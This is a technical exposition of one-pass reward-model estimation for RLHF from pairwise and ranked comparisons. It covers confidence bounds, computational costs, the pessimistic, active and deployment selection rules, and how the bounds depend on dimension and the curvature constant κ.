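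The order of the comparisons matters because η is greater than 1. The update counts the newest loss in full but divides the quadratic for the past by η, so the past has less than half the weight it would have in a refit. This bias towards recent comparisons persists in long runs. Once there are enough comparisons for λ to be negligible and the estimate is near θ*, comparison i's influence on the estimate after t comparisons is proportional to (i/t)^(η−1). With η = 2.35, the newest comparison has 2.35 times the influence it would have if all comparisons counted equally, one from halfway through has 0.92 times, and one from a tenth of the way in has 0.11 times. The latest half of the comparisons has about 80% of the total influence.

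Unequal weights waste some information. If comparisons come from a fixed source, standard theory for updates of this kind gives the one-pass estimate a variance η²/(2η − 1) times that of maximum likelihood. The factor is 1.49 here, so the learner needs about 49% more comparisons than a refit to reach the same accuracy. The factor would be 1 if η were 1, but the proof requires a larger η, which also grows with the assumed bound on rewards. At BL = 5, η is 6.35 and the factor is 3.4. The variance of the one-pass estimate therefore shrinks at the same rate as that of maximum likelihood, but it is larger by a constant factor, which increases if B is set higher than necessary.

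### What constant time leaves out

Li and colleagues describe the cost of an update as O(1), which means that it does not grow with the number of comparisons seen. It does grow with d. Inverting H̃ₜ from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations. The Sherman–Morrison formula reduces this to order d², because each comparison adds only a multiple w of a single zzᵀ to the matrix:

(H + w zzᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − w H⁻¹z zᵀH⁻¹ / (1 + w zᵀH⁻¹z)

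For each comparison, a learner that stores H⁻¹ computes one product H⁻¹z and corrects the matrix once, which takes about 4d² additions and multiplications. At d = 4,096 that is 67 million, as much as 4,096 gradient evaluations on stored feature differences. Over 30,000 comparisons, the updates take about 2 trillion operations, 38 times fewer than the 76 trillion estimated above for refitting every time. Counting each update as one gradient evaluation would overstate this ratio as about 150,000.

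Under passive collection, a learner that refits once at the end needs about 5 billion operations to compute the estimate, plus about a trillion to form H for the confidence set. This total is less than the one-pass learner uses, so with fixed features the main advantage of one-pass updating in this setting is that it uses less memory.

The matrix takes up memory too, as much as d stored feature differences, because it has d² entries. At d = 4,096, that is 67 megabytes in single precision. The one-pass learner therefore saves memory only after more than 4,096 comparisons. Li and colleagues used 6,400 comparisons in their active-collection experiments, and storing every feature difference would have taken 105 megabytes. Storing 30,000 would take 490 megabytes, about seven times the size of the matrix.

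Projection, step 4, takes further computation that Li and colleagues explicitly leave out of their d² count. When θ′ lands outside the permitted ball, the closest point in the ball is (H̃ + νI)⁻¹H̃θ′ for some ν > 0, and the learner has to search for the ν that gives this point length B. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study the same update for a wider class of models in *Generalized Linear Bandits*. They put the projection at order d³ operations, so their total per round is also order d³. At d = 4,096, d³ is about 69 billion. Zhang and Sugiyama mention an approximate projection that takes order d² log(1/ε) operations for an error of ε. The learner can skip the projection whenever the length of θ′ is already at most B.

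The implicit and second-order updates are both fast when there are few features. Zhang and Sugiyama timed four algorithms on simulated logistic bandits with two-dimensional features over a few thousand rounds. The algorithm that refits took 789 seconds in total, the implicit update with slope tests took 9.8, and the second-order update took 3.9. The implicit and second-order updates had similar regret. An older constant-time method, whose regret bound is proportional to κ, took 3.0 seconds.

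For larger d, one option is to compress the matrix. *Efficient Multinomial Logistic Bandit via Frequent Directions* (2026) uses sketching to replace the full matrix with a much smaller summary of its main directions. This introduces an additional factor in the regret bound, which depends on how much curvature the summary leaves out. Li and colleagues avoid the matrix altogether in their language-model experiments, using approximations that the theorem does not cover.

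### Why the estimate stays close to the truth

The central guarantee of Li and colleagues is a lemma about the error of the one-pass estimate. Set η as above, and let

λ = 84√2 η (dL² + BL³)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality ‖θₜ − θ*‖_{Hₜ} ≤ βₜ holds at every round t, where the radius βₜ is of order √d (log(t/δ))². The proof tracks how the squared error changes from one comparison to the next.

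It starts from a general property of mirror descent. If θₜ₊₁ minimises f(θ) + (1/2η)‖θ − θₜ‖²_{Hₜ} over the ball, then

2η ∇f(θₜ₊₁)ᵀ(θₜ₊₁ − θ*) ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖²_{Hₜ} − ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖²_{Hₜ} − ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖²_{Hₜ}

Here f is the approximate loss ℓ̃ₜ. The last term is negative, and its magnitude grows with the size of the step. Zhang and Sugiyama point out that earlier analyses ignored this term, but their own proof depends on it.

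Next, the proof needs a lower bound on the logistic loss at θ*:

ℓₜ(θ*) ≥ ℓₜ(θₜ₊₁) + ∇ℓₜ(θₜ₊₁)ᵀ(θ* − θₜ₊₁) + (1/2η) σ′(zₜᵀθₜ₊₁) (zₜᵀ(θ* − θₜ₊₁))²

For an exactly quadratic loss, the coefficient of the last term would be ½. The logistic loss flattens away from its most curved point, so the coefficient has to be smaller, and 1/2η is 0.21 when BL = 1. This is where the value of η comes from. The curvature in this bound is that of the newest loss at θₜ₊₁, exactly what step 5 adds to the matrix. Combining the two inequalities therefore turns the error in the Hₜ norm into the error in the Hₜ₊₁ norm:

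‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖²_{Hₜ₊₁} ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖²_{Hₜ} + 2η(ℓₜ(θ*) − ℓₜ(θₜ₊₁)) + 2ηEₜ − ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖²_{Hₜ}

The term Eₜ is the error from using ℓ̃ₜ in place of ℓₜ. Self-concordance limits how fast the curvature can change, which gives 2ηEₜ ≤ 12√2 BL³η‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖². Because this bound is a constant times the squared step, the negative term offsets it when λ is large enough.

Adding up these inequalities over all rounds leaves the initial error, at most 4λB², and the sum of the loss differences ℓₜ(θ*) − ℓₜ(θₜ₊₁). This sum measures how much better the learner's estimates predict the answers than the true parameter does. It is hard to bound because θₜ₊₁ already takes yₜ into account. If the learner had fixed each estimate before seeing the answer, the true parameter would predict at least as well on average, and the sum would tend to be negative or small.

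The example with one feature shows the problem. Suppose θ* = 0, so that a win and a loss are equally likely. After a win, the estimate moves to 0.74, and its logistic loss on that win is 0.39, compared with 0.69 for θ*. After a loss, it moves to −0.74, and its logistic loss is again 0.30 lower than that of θ*. Because the updated estimate has the lower logistic loss in both cases, the differences do not average to zero, and the usual concentration inequalities do not apply.

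Zhang and Sugiyama resolve this by comparing both sides with a forecaster that does not use yₜ. It predicts a win with the average probability

pₜ = E[σ(zₜᵀθ)], where θ ~ N(θₜ, cHₜ⁻¹)

The normal distribution is centred on the old estimate and is widest in the directions where that estimate is most uncertain. The sum of loss differences then splits into two parts: (a) the loss of θ* minus the loss of the forecaster, and (b) the loss of the forecaster minus the loss of θₜ₊₁.

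Zhang and colleagues give the simplest argument for part (a). Consider the ratio between the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual answer and the probability that θ* gave to it. If the true chance of a win is p*, the expected ratio is

p* × pₜ/p* + (1 − p*) × (1 − pₜ)/(1 − p*) = 1

The product of these ratios over all rounds therefore starts at 1 and does not rise on average. A non-negative process like this has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The logarithm of the product is part (a), so with probability at least 1 − δ, part (a) stays below log(1/δ) at every round. At δ = 0.05, this limit is 3.0.

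Part (b) compares the forecaster with an estimate computed after the outcome is known. Shifting the normal distribution from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ adds a term ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖²_{Hₜ}/(2c), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Averaging over the shifted distribution instead of using its centre adds a second term that depends on its spread. The spread shrinks as Hₜ grows, and the spread terms add up to order cd log t over t rounds. This step requires the distribution to be narrow enough that the curvature of the loss varies little across it. With d independent directions, its expected squared width can be as large as cd/λ, so the proof needs λ to grow in proportion to d.

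To handle the squared steps, Li and colleagues set c = 7η/6. After multiplication by 2η, the term from shifting the distribution then cancels six sevenths of the negative term in the main inequality. The remaining seventh is at least (λ/7)‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖², which is enough to offset the expansion error if λ ≥ 84√2 BL³η. Together with the requirement from part (b), this gives the prescribed λ. Since λ is proportional to d, so is the initial error 4λB², and the radius is of order √d for a fixed B, up to logarithms.

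### Putting numbers into the bound

With B = L = 1 and d = 4,096, the prescribed λ is 84√2 × 2.35 × 4,097, or about 1.14 million. With the full formula in the proof instead of the O notation, the squared radius after 6,400 comparisons at δ = 0.05 is 186 million, so the radius is about 13,640.

Two permitted parameters have length at most 1, so they are at most 2 apart. A feature difference has length at most 2 and σ′ is at most ¼, so each comparison adds at most 1 to the largest eigenvalue of H. After 6,400 comparisons, two permitted parameters are therefore at most 2√(1,142,000 + 6,400), or about 2,143, apart in the H norm. The confidence radius is more than six times this distance, so the confidence set certainly contains θ*, but only because it contains every parameter the assumptions allow.

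The estimate hardly moves either. Each step has length at most 2η/λ, so after 6,400 comparisons θ is within 0.027 of its starting point at zero. The slope σ′ is then almost exactly ¼ for every comparison, so the local Hessian matrix contains almost no local information. In the one-feature example, the prescribed λ is 558, and the first win would move the estimate by 0.002 instead of 0.74.

Most of the excess comes from part (a). Li and colleagues bound it with a formula from earlier work that multiplies λ by a logarithm of t. That formula gives 38.7 million here, whereas the argument of Zhang and colleagues gives 3.0. The table converts the constants of Zhang and colleagues, who assume features of length at most 1, to the same units. Its last two rows give the smallest number of comparisons after which the set could rule out any parameter at all, in the most favourable case where every comparison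 is as informative as possible and all point in the same direction.

| B = L = 1, δ = 0.05 | Li and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| λ at d = 4,096 | 1,142,000 | 688,000 |
| Radius after 6,400 comparisons | 13,640 | 1,705 |
| Largest distance in the parameter set | 2,143 | 1,667 |
| Comparisons before the set can exclude anything, d = 4,096 | 87.5 million | 42,000 |
| The same, d = 5 | 209,000 | 56 |

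With 4,096 features and 6,400 comparisons, the sharper analysis still narrowly fails to give an informative guarantee. With five features, the guarantee can become informative after a few dozen comparisons. The update rule has the same form in both columns, so the numbers in the first column reflect the proof more than how well the method works.

*Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* states a rival improvement for choices among several options, a radius of order √(d log t) + B√d, where the previous bound multiplied B√d by log t. Zhang and colleagues dispute one step of the proof, which uses a normal distribution cut off at a fixed distance. As they restate it, the step requires the integral of a function over a large region to be no greater than the integral of a faster-decaying function over a smaller region inside it. They call this unlikely to hold in general.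 It cannot hold in that form, because both functions are positive and the first is at least as large everywhere. The bound may still be true, but it would need another proof.

The dependence on d might also be too pessimistic for language models, whose features may vary mainly in a few directions. In *Neural Logistic Bandits*, Bae and Lee (2026) prove bounds that replace d with an effective dimension. This dimension is the logarithm of a determinant built from the observed features, and it stays small if the features lie mostly in a few directions. But their learner retrains on all past observations in every round, and their inequality concerns the noise in the total gradient, which a one-pass learner never computes.

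In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues set λ = d and every other parameter as the theory requires, reasoning that real problems are usually more benign than the worst case. In their logistic simulations, where θ* has length 3, 5 or 7, this λ is 56 to 112 times smaller than the theorem requires. The one-pass method then performs well, with somewhat more regret than the best refitting method and far less computation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference in regret to the refitting method's weaker dependence on κ and on the bound on the length of θ*. The refitting analysis removes that bound from the leading term of the regret, while the one-pass analysis still contains it, which they trace to using each observation only once.

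## From an accurate reward to a good policy

A confidence set bounds the error in the estimated reward. How the learner should use that estimate to choose responses depends on how much control it has over the comparisons. A learner working from a log of old comparisons should avoid responses whose rewards are uncertain, while one that can choose what raters compare should seek those responses out to reduce the uncertainty. In deployment, the learner has to balance exploring uncertain responses against giving good ones, because every response it tries goes to a user.

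*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, the first version of Li, Qian and colleagues' (2025) paper on one-pass updates, gives a selection rule and a theorem for each of the three protocols. The proofs use the one-pass estimate only through its confidence set, whose radius β in the H norm is of order √d up to logarithmic factors.

### Passive collection

The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward, can fail under passive collection. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a four-response problem in which the policy's expected gap is at least 0.1, however many comparisons the log contains.

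A greedy policy can choose badly because it maximises over noisy reward estimates. Suppose a good response has appeared in thousands of comparisons and a bad one in a single comparison, which it happened to win. The bad response's estimated reward can be so high that the greedy policy chooses it. Gao and colleagues observed in 2022 that as a policy is trained to maximise a fitted reward, the true reward first rises and then falls. Zhu and colleagues connect their own result with this effect, which is called over-optimisation.

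The remedy is pessimism. Write φ̄(π) for the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, taken over the distribution of prompts. The learner scores each policy by

J(π) = φ̄(π)ᵀθ − β ‖φ̄(π)‖_{H⁻¹}

where θ is the final estimate, and it chooses the policy with the highest score. The first term is the policy's estimated reward. The penalty is the largest error in that reward that the confidence set allows, so J(π) is the lowest value that any parameter in the ellipsoid gives the policy. A response that won its only comparison now receives a large deduction.

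Li and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the gap of the chosen policy is at most of order √d ‖φ̄(π*)‖_{H⁻¹}, up to logarithms. If the confidence set contains θ*, the score of a policy never exceeds its true value, and falls short of it by at most twice the penalty. Writing π̂ for the chosen policy, this gives

true value of π̂ ≥ J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) ≥ true value of π* − 2β ‖φ̄(π*)‖_{H⁻¹}

The middle step holds because π̂ has the highest score. Only the features of the best policy appear in the final bound, so the log does not have to cover bad responses well. Zhu and colleagues note that the same argument works with any other policy in place of π*. If the log covers the best policy poorly but covers a decent one well, the learner does nearly as well as the decent policy.

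Zhu and colleagues had already proved a bound of this form for the same selection rule, but with κ√d instead of √d and V instead of H. The newer bound is smaller by a factor of √κ, entirely because its confidence set is sharper.

### Directions that the log does not cover

Theorists call ‖φ̄(π*)‖_{H⁻¹} a coverage term or concentrability coefficient. It is small only if the comparisons provide information in every direction where φ̄(π*) has a component.

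Suppose that φ̄(π*) = (1, 1) in the blue-sky example, where the two features are accuracy and brevity. One log contains only pairs of equally brief responses that differ by one unit in accuracy. In another log, half the pairs differ by one unit in accuracy and half by one unit in brevity. The coverage terms below use λ = 1 and a slope of ¼ for every comparison.

| Comparisons | All pairs differ in accuracy | Half differ in accuracy, half in brevity |
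|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

In the first log, H grows in the accuracy direction but stays at λ in the brevity direction, so the coverage term never falls below 1/√λ. Increasing λ does not help, because the squared radius includes the initial error 4λB². This makes β at least 2B√λ, so the bound on the gap is at least 4B whatever the value of λ. Any two permitted values of the brevity weight differ by at most 2B, so the bound adds nothing to what the learner assumed about this weight at the start.

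No estimator could determine the brevity weight from this log. The two responses in each pair are equally brief, so the raters' answers have the same probabilities whatever that weight is. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the accuracy weight more precise but leave the brevity weight unknown.

Some uncovered directions don't affect which response is best. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparisons measure only the second weight. The learner needs only that weight to choose between the responses, but the coverage term of the response (1, 1) stays large because it also includes the first feature. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector v from every feature vector. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the first feature from the coverage term.

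This matters for language models because any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so no comparison can cover it. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Li and colleagues included v in the bound in the first version of their paper but left it out of the revised theorem, so the revised bound can stay large even when the log contains everything needed to find the best policy.

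The pessimistic rule is also hard to compute. Its penalty depends on an average over all prompts, so the learner cannot choose the response to each prompt separately. With 100 prompts and two responses to each, there are about 10³⁰ policies to score, and the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best one. Zhu and colleagues add that the rule may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. As a practical substitute, they point to the training of InstructGPT, in which OpenAI penalised policies for moving away from the original model. That penalty keeps the policy near familiar responses, but it measures distance from the original model instead of uncertainty about the reward, so it also discourages responses that the original model rarely gives, even if raters have judged them many times.

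### Active collection

If a log covered all d directions evenly, with feature differences of length 1, V would be about T/d in every direction. The coverage term for a vector of length 1, measured in the V⁻¹ norm, would then be about √(d/T), and multiplying by √(κd) gives a gap of order d√(κ/T). Active collection achieves this rate without needing such a log.

At each round, the learner searches the pool for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest uncertainty,

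(xₜ, aₜ, a′ₜ) = argmax ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′)‖_{Hₜ⁻¹}

and requests a comparison. Zhu and colleagues had suggested this approach in a remark, and Das and colleagues analysed it with maximum likelihood refitting. The rule ignores whether a response is likely to be good. It even ignores the raters' answers, except for their effect on the slopes in H. If V replaces H, as in the practical version of Das and colleagues, and the features are fixed, a company could work out the whole list of comparisons before hiring any raters.

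After T comparisons, the learner averages all its estimates and picks the response with the highest reward under the average, θ̄. Li and colleagues prove that the gap is then of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithms. For any prompt x, let u be the feature difference between the best response and the chosen one. The chosen response looks at least as good under θ̄, so uᵀθ̄ ≤ 0, and the loss at x is

uᵀθ* ≤ uᵀ(θ* − θ̄) = (1/T) Σ uᵀ(θ* − θₜ) ≤ (β/T) Σ ‖u‖_{Hₜ⁻¹} ≤ (β/T) Σ ‖zₜ‖_{Hₜ⁻¹}

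The last step uses the selection rule. At every round, the learner could have requested a comparison between the best response and the chosen one, but it requested a pair that was at least as uncertain. The total uncertainty of the requested pairs therefore bounds the loss at every prompt in the pool, which is stronger than the bound on the average loss that Li and colleagues state.

The elliptic potential lemma limits this total. Comparing a pair with feature difference z multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + ‖z‖²_{V⁻¹}, so a very uncertain pair makes the determinant much larger. But feature differences have length at most 2L, which limits how large the determinant can be after T comparisons. If V starts at κλI, as it does in this proof, the result is

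Σ ‖zₜ‖²_{Vₜ⁻¹} ≤ 2d log(1 + 4TL²/(κλd))

In the simplest case, there is one feature, z = 1 in every round, and V starts at 1. The squared uncertainties are then 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and they add up to only 9.8 after 10,000 comparisons. With d features, each direction has a series like this, which produces the factor d.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the uncertainties themselves is at most √T times the square root of this bound, which is of order √(dT). Converting from V to H multiplies the result by √κ. Multiplying by β and dividing by T then gives √d × √(κdT)/T = d√(κ/T).

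Das and colleagues obtained the same rate, and the averaging comes from their algorithm. Their matrix can shrink in some directions when a refit changes the slopes, but the one-pass matrix never shrinks. The final uncertainty of u is therefore no larger than at any earlier round, so the last estimate alone satisfies the same bound. A one-pass learner could therefore skip the averaging, which gives weight to early estimates based on very few comparisons.

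### Why random prompts can fail

Das and colleagues argue against choosing prompts at random using an instance with 9,999 ordinary prompts, one odd prompt and only two features. The feature difference between the better and worse response is (1, 0) at the ordinary prompts and (−½, √3/2) at the odd one. The true parameter is 18.4 × (½, √3/2), so the better response is 9.2 units better at every prompt.

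If the random draws all miss the odd prompt and the better response wins every time, the answers give evidence only about the first weight. The refit maximises the likelihood by putting all the permitted length into that weight, which gives (18.4, 0). At the odd prompt, this parameter predicts a difference of −9.2.

The uncertainty rule avoids the mistake almost at once. Both feature differences have length 1, so they start out equally uncertain. Whichever one the learner picks first becomes less uncertain than the other, so the learner picks the other one second. With probability 99.98%, the better response wins both comparisons, in which case the refit treats the two directions symmetrically and recovers the true parameter exactly.

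The example depends on a budget of comparisons far smaller than the pool of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, random sampling takes 10,000 draws on average to find the odd one, and the gap for random sampling eventually falls if the pool is fixed. Das and colleagues assume far fewer comparisons than prompts, and argue that the problem would otherwise be trivial because the learner could collect data for every prompt.

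Finding the most uncertain pair has a cost that does not appear in the update time. At d = 4,096, computing the uncertainty of one pair from H⁻¹ takes about 34 million operations. For a pool of 30,000 pairs that is a trillion operations per round, or 15,000 times as many as the one-pass reward update takes. A shortcut is to store the uncertainty of every pair and correct it after each comparison. If the newest comparison has feature difference zₜ and slope w, the squared uncertainty of a pair with feature difference z falls by

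w (zᵀH⁻¹zₜ)² / (1 + w zₜᵀH⁻¹zₜ)

The learner computes H⁻¹zₜ once, then needs one inner product per pair. This reduces the search to about 250 million operations, four times as many as the update requires. A learner that recomputes H after each refit could not use this shortcut.

### Deployment

In deployment, requesting the most uncertain pair would give users many bad answers, while showing the two apparently best responses might never reveal that a third is better. Li and colleagues make the first response the one with the highest estimated reward,

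aₜ = argmax φ(xₜ, a)ᵀθₜ

and choose the second for its reward plus its distance from the first,

a′ₜ = argmax { φ(xₜ, a′)ᵀθₜ + β ‖φ(xₜ, a′) − φ(xₜ, aₜ)‖_{Hₜ⁻¹} }

Suppose the first response has an estimated reward of 2.0. One alternative has an estimate of 1.9 and an uncertainty bonus of 0.05, for a score of 1.95. Another has an estimate of 1.5 and a bonus of 0.8, for a score of 2.3, so the learner shows it second. The first response can also be shown second, with no bonus and a score of 2.0. Once no alternative scores above 2.0, the learner shows the same response twice. This comparison provides no information, but none is needed because no parameter in the confidence set makes any alternative better.

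Their third theorem bounds the regret by order d√(κT), up to logarithms. The proof compares the loss in each round with the uncertainty of the pair. Let D be the feature difference between the best response and aₜ, and let z be the difference between aₜ and a′ₜ. All norms below are in Hₜ⁻¹. The losses of the two responses add up to

2Dᵀθ* + zᵀθ*

The confidence set gives Dᵀθ* ≤ Dᵀθₜ + β‖D‖ and zᵀθ* ≤ zᵀθₜ + β‖z‖. The best response was also a candidate for the second place, and a′ₜ scored at least as high, so

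Dᵀθₜ + β‖D‖ ≤ β‖z‖ − zᵀθₜ

Putting these together, the two losses add up to at most

2(β‖z‖ − zᵀθₜ) + zᵀθₜ + β‖z‖ = 3β‖z‖ − zᵀθₜ ≤ 3β‖z‖

because aₜ has the highest estimated reward, which makes zᵀθₜ at least zero. The regret of the round is half of this. A round can therefore be costly only if the pair was very uncertain, and the elliptic potential lemma limits the total uncertainty over all rounds. Summing gives √d × √(κdT) = d√(κT). The argument does not use the distribution of the prompts, so the guarantee holds even if users change what they ask about.

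The rule printed in the paper multiplies the distance by β, but the proof in the appendix uses 2β. Using 2β still gives the bound 3β‖z‖, because Dᵀθₜ is never positive. The discrepancy therefore affects how strongly the learner explores but not the theorem.

The size of β affects users more. With the radius and λ worked out above for B = L = 1 and d = 4,096, the bonus after 6,400 comparisons is nearly 13 times the distance between the two responses' feature vectors, while their estimated rewards differ by at most 0.027 times that distance. The second response would therefore be almost exactly the one whose features are farthest from the first's, however bad it was. A usable system needs a much smaller radius than the one in the theorem.

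Li and colleagues compare their bound with the one in *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021). *Dueling RL* studies preferences between whole sequences of actions and, like Li and colleagues, measures regret by the average of the pair. Its learner first discards every policy that some other policy clearly beats, given the uncertainty. It then runs the two remaining policies that differ most in the uncertain directions. For single responses, this rule selects two answers that could each be the best, but it may leave out the one that currently looks best. The regret bound in *Dueling RL* is of order κd√T when the learner knows how actions lead from one state to the next. The bound of Li and colleagues is smaller by a factor of √κ, again because of the confidence set.

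### Deciding when to ask

The deployment rule requests a preference in every round, although many of the answers add little. The learner of Ji and colleagues pairs a random response with one chosen to have the largest plausible advantage over it, and requests a preference only when the pair's uncertainty exceeds a threshold Γ. Before each request, it redraws the chosen response from its current policy, and afterwards it updates the policy.

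The threshold relies on an assumption that the other theorems do not make, that the smallest gap Δ between the best response and any suboptimal one is positive. Ji and colleagues choose Γ so that 2βΓ < Δ. When the uncertainty is below Γ, the chosen response falls short of the best by at most 2βΓ, which is less than Δ, so the shortfall must be zero. Rounds without a query therefore add nothing to the one-response regret.

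Each query concerns a pair whose squared uncertainty is above Γ². By the elliptic potential lemma, these squared uncertainties sum to at most order d, so there can be only about d/Γ² queries. Ji and colleagues treat κ as a constant and state bounds of order d²/Δ² on the number of queries and d²/Δ on regret, however long the system runs. Their lemmas use a radius proportional to κ√d, which makes Γ proportional to Δ/(κ√d) and multiplies both bounds by κ², or about 30,000 at κ = 172.

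Neither bound grows with the number of available responses, except through logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues point out that in earlier work by Sekhari and colleagues, the regret bound grows with the square of this number and the query bound with its cube, which would make both bounds useless for a language model that can write an enormous number of responses.

A constant regret bound improves on one that grows with √T only after many rounds. With Γ = 0 the learner makes a query in every round, and Ji and colleagues give its regret as order d√T. The constant bound d²/Δ is smaller only when T exceeds d²/Δ², which is also their bound on the number of queries. At d = 4,096 and Δ = 0.1, this threshold is 1.7 billion rounds, even without the factor of κ².

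The learner also has to know Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when it is unknown. A guess that is too small only adds queries, but with one that is too large, the learner may stop querying while it still prefers a suboptimal response, and then lose reward in every later round.

### How many comparisons the bounds require

For active collection, the factor C in the formula T = C²/ε² is d√κ, so the sufficient number of comparisons is

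T = d²κ/ε²

With d = 4,096 and κ = 172, the values from the experiments of Li and colleagues, a gap of 0.1 requires about 3 × 10¹¹ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Deployment needs the same number of rounds to reduce the average regret to 0.1.

Li and colleagues used 6,400 comparisons in their active-collection experiments. With that many comparisons, the formula gives an upper bound of about 670 on the gap. If κ is 172, rewards can differ by at most 5.1, so no policy can have a gap larger than 5.1. The bound falls below 5.1 only after about 110 million comparisons. The table shows how the numbers change with fewer features and more moderate rewards.

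| Features d | κ | Largest possible gap | Bound after 6,400 comparisons | Comparisons for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 172 | 5.1 | 670 | 290 billion |
| 50 | 172 | 5.1 | 8.2 | 43 million |
| 50 | 9.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 0.39 | 95,000 |

The prescribed λ, about 1.14 million when B = L = 1, also delays the 1/√T rate. If the comparisons spread over all 4,096 directions, doubling H in every direction takes at least 4.7 billion of them. Until then, the uncertainty of the least certain pair may fall very little.

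The bounds are loose, but they can still help with choosing a method. On one problem constructed by Zhu and colleagues, the greedy policy has a gap of at least 0.1 however large the log is, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrinks towards zero as the log grows. This difference does not depend on constants. The proofs also use a quantity that a developer can compute and act on, the uncertainty ‖z‖_{H⁻¹} of a pair. They show why the learner should avoid this uncertainty, seek it or balance it against reward, depending on the protocol.

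Once the initial λ no longer dominates, the formula also gives a rough guide to scaling. For example, doubling the number of features should require four times as many comparisons to keep the upper bound the same. The true gap may fall faster than the bound.

Reducing d would help most, since T grows with its square. One factor of √d in the gap comes from the elliptic potential lemma, and this factor shrinks without any change to the algorithm if the features vary in only a few directions. Zhu and colleagues expect something like this, because the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. If 4,096 features varied in only 50 directions, the number of comparisons needed for a gap of 0.1 would drop from 290 billion to 3.5 billion.

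The other √d comes from the radius, because the prescribed λ depends on the number of features rather than the number of directions they vary in. To reduce this factor too, the learner must project the features onto the 50 directions before it starts, which lowers the requirement to 43 million. It can find these directions from the prompts and responses alone. But if it discards a feature that raters care about, the reward is no longer linear in the remaining features, and more comparisons will not reduce the resulting error.

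## Whether large reward differences must raise the number of comparisons

The curvature constant κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so a gap bound of order d√(κ/T) gets worse as the best and worst responses differ more in reward. This is puzzling, because if raters choose one response over another 993 times in 1,000, a learner ought to find the better one almost immediately.

In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li and colleagues stated their belief that the factor √κ is still unavoidable, but they gave no proof and dropped the claim from the revised paper. They reasoned that the gap measures lost reward rather than lost preference probability. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by 5 and the learner estimates the difference as 6. It then predicts that the better response wins with probability 99.8% instead of 99.3%, which hardly matters for predicting answers, even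 though the error in the reward difference is 1.

### Where the argument breaks

The argument is partly correct. Lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of a reward difference, so a learner that must measure every difference to the same accuracy cannot avoid the factor √κ.

However, a policy loses reward only when the learner puts two responses in the wrong order, so mistaking a difference of 5 for a difference of 6 does no harm. If the learner knows every reward difference to within 1, it cannot choose a response more than 1 worse than the best. Its remaining mistakes therefore all involve pairs whose rewards differ by at most 1, and for those pairs 1/σ′ is at most 5.1, however large κ is.

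The argument also assumes that the learner has to get its information from lopsided comparisons, which can be true under passive collection. For example, the raters in a log may have compared responses A and B only with a bad response C, which is 5.1 worse than A and 5 worse than B. To rank A against B, the learner must subtract two poorly measured differences, which takes about 158 times as many comparisons as comparing A with B directly. In a log like this, a large κ does raise the number of comparisons needed, and a better estimator won't change that.

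Under active collection the learner could request the direct comparison, but the selection rule of Li and colleagues doesn't favour it. The rule selects the pair with the largest ‖z‖_{H⁻¹}, regardless of how predictable the answer is. Suppose two pairs have feature differences of length 1 in separate directions, one with a reward difference of 0.1 and the other with a difference of 5. After n comparisons of a pair, its squared uncertainty is about 1/(nσ′). The rule keeps the two uncertainties level, so 97% of the comparisons go to the second pair, whose answer is almost certain. Here √κ comes from the algorithm's behaviour and not just from slack in the proof, but a different rule could avoid it.

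### Ranking several responses at once

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) analyse such a rule in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. In each round, a prompt arrives from a fixed distribution, the learner picks a set Sₜ of 2 to K responses, and a rater ranks them all.

They assume the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top down. The rater picks the best response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, removes it, and picks again from the rest. If the ranking is a₁, a₂, …, aₘ, its probability is

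P = Πⱼ exp(r(x, aⱼ)) / Σ_{k≥j} exp(r(x, aₖ))

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the rater puts the best one first 67% of the time and then orders the other two correctly 73% of the time, so the whole ranking is right 49% of the time.

The learner can treat each successive choice in a ranking as one observation, or it can use rank-breaking, which treats every pair in the ranking as a separate comparison. A ranking of eight responses contains 28 pairs. In both cases Lee and colleagues update the estimate by online mirror descent, so the learner can discard each ranking after using it.

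Their selection rule scores a set of responses by

f(S) = (1/|S|) Σ σ′(zᵀθₜ) ‖z‖²_{Hₜ⁻¹}

where the sum runs over all pairs in S. (This is the version for rank-breaking.) The learner starts with the highest-scoring pair and adds the response that raises the score most, until it has K responses or every addition would lower the score.

The rule of Li and colleagues lacks the slope σ′. For a pair that the learner has compared n times, the squared uncertainty is about 1/(nσ′). The score multiplies this by σ′, so the slope cancels and the score is proportional to 1/n. A learner using this score would split its comparisons evenly between the two pairs above.

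### How κ leaves the leading term

With rank-breaking, Lee and colleagues bound the gap by order

(d/T) √(Σₜ 1/|Sₜ|) + d²e^{6B}/T

up to logarithms and powers of B, for feature vectors of length at most 1. (They define κ as e^(−6B), a small number, so they write the last term as d²/(κT).) If every set has K responses, the first term is d/√(KT), which contains no κ.

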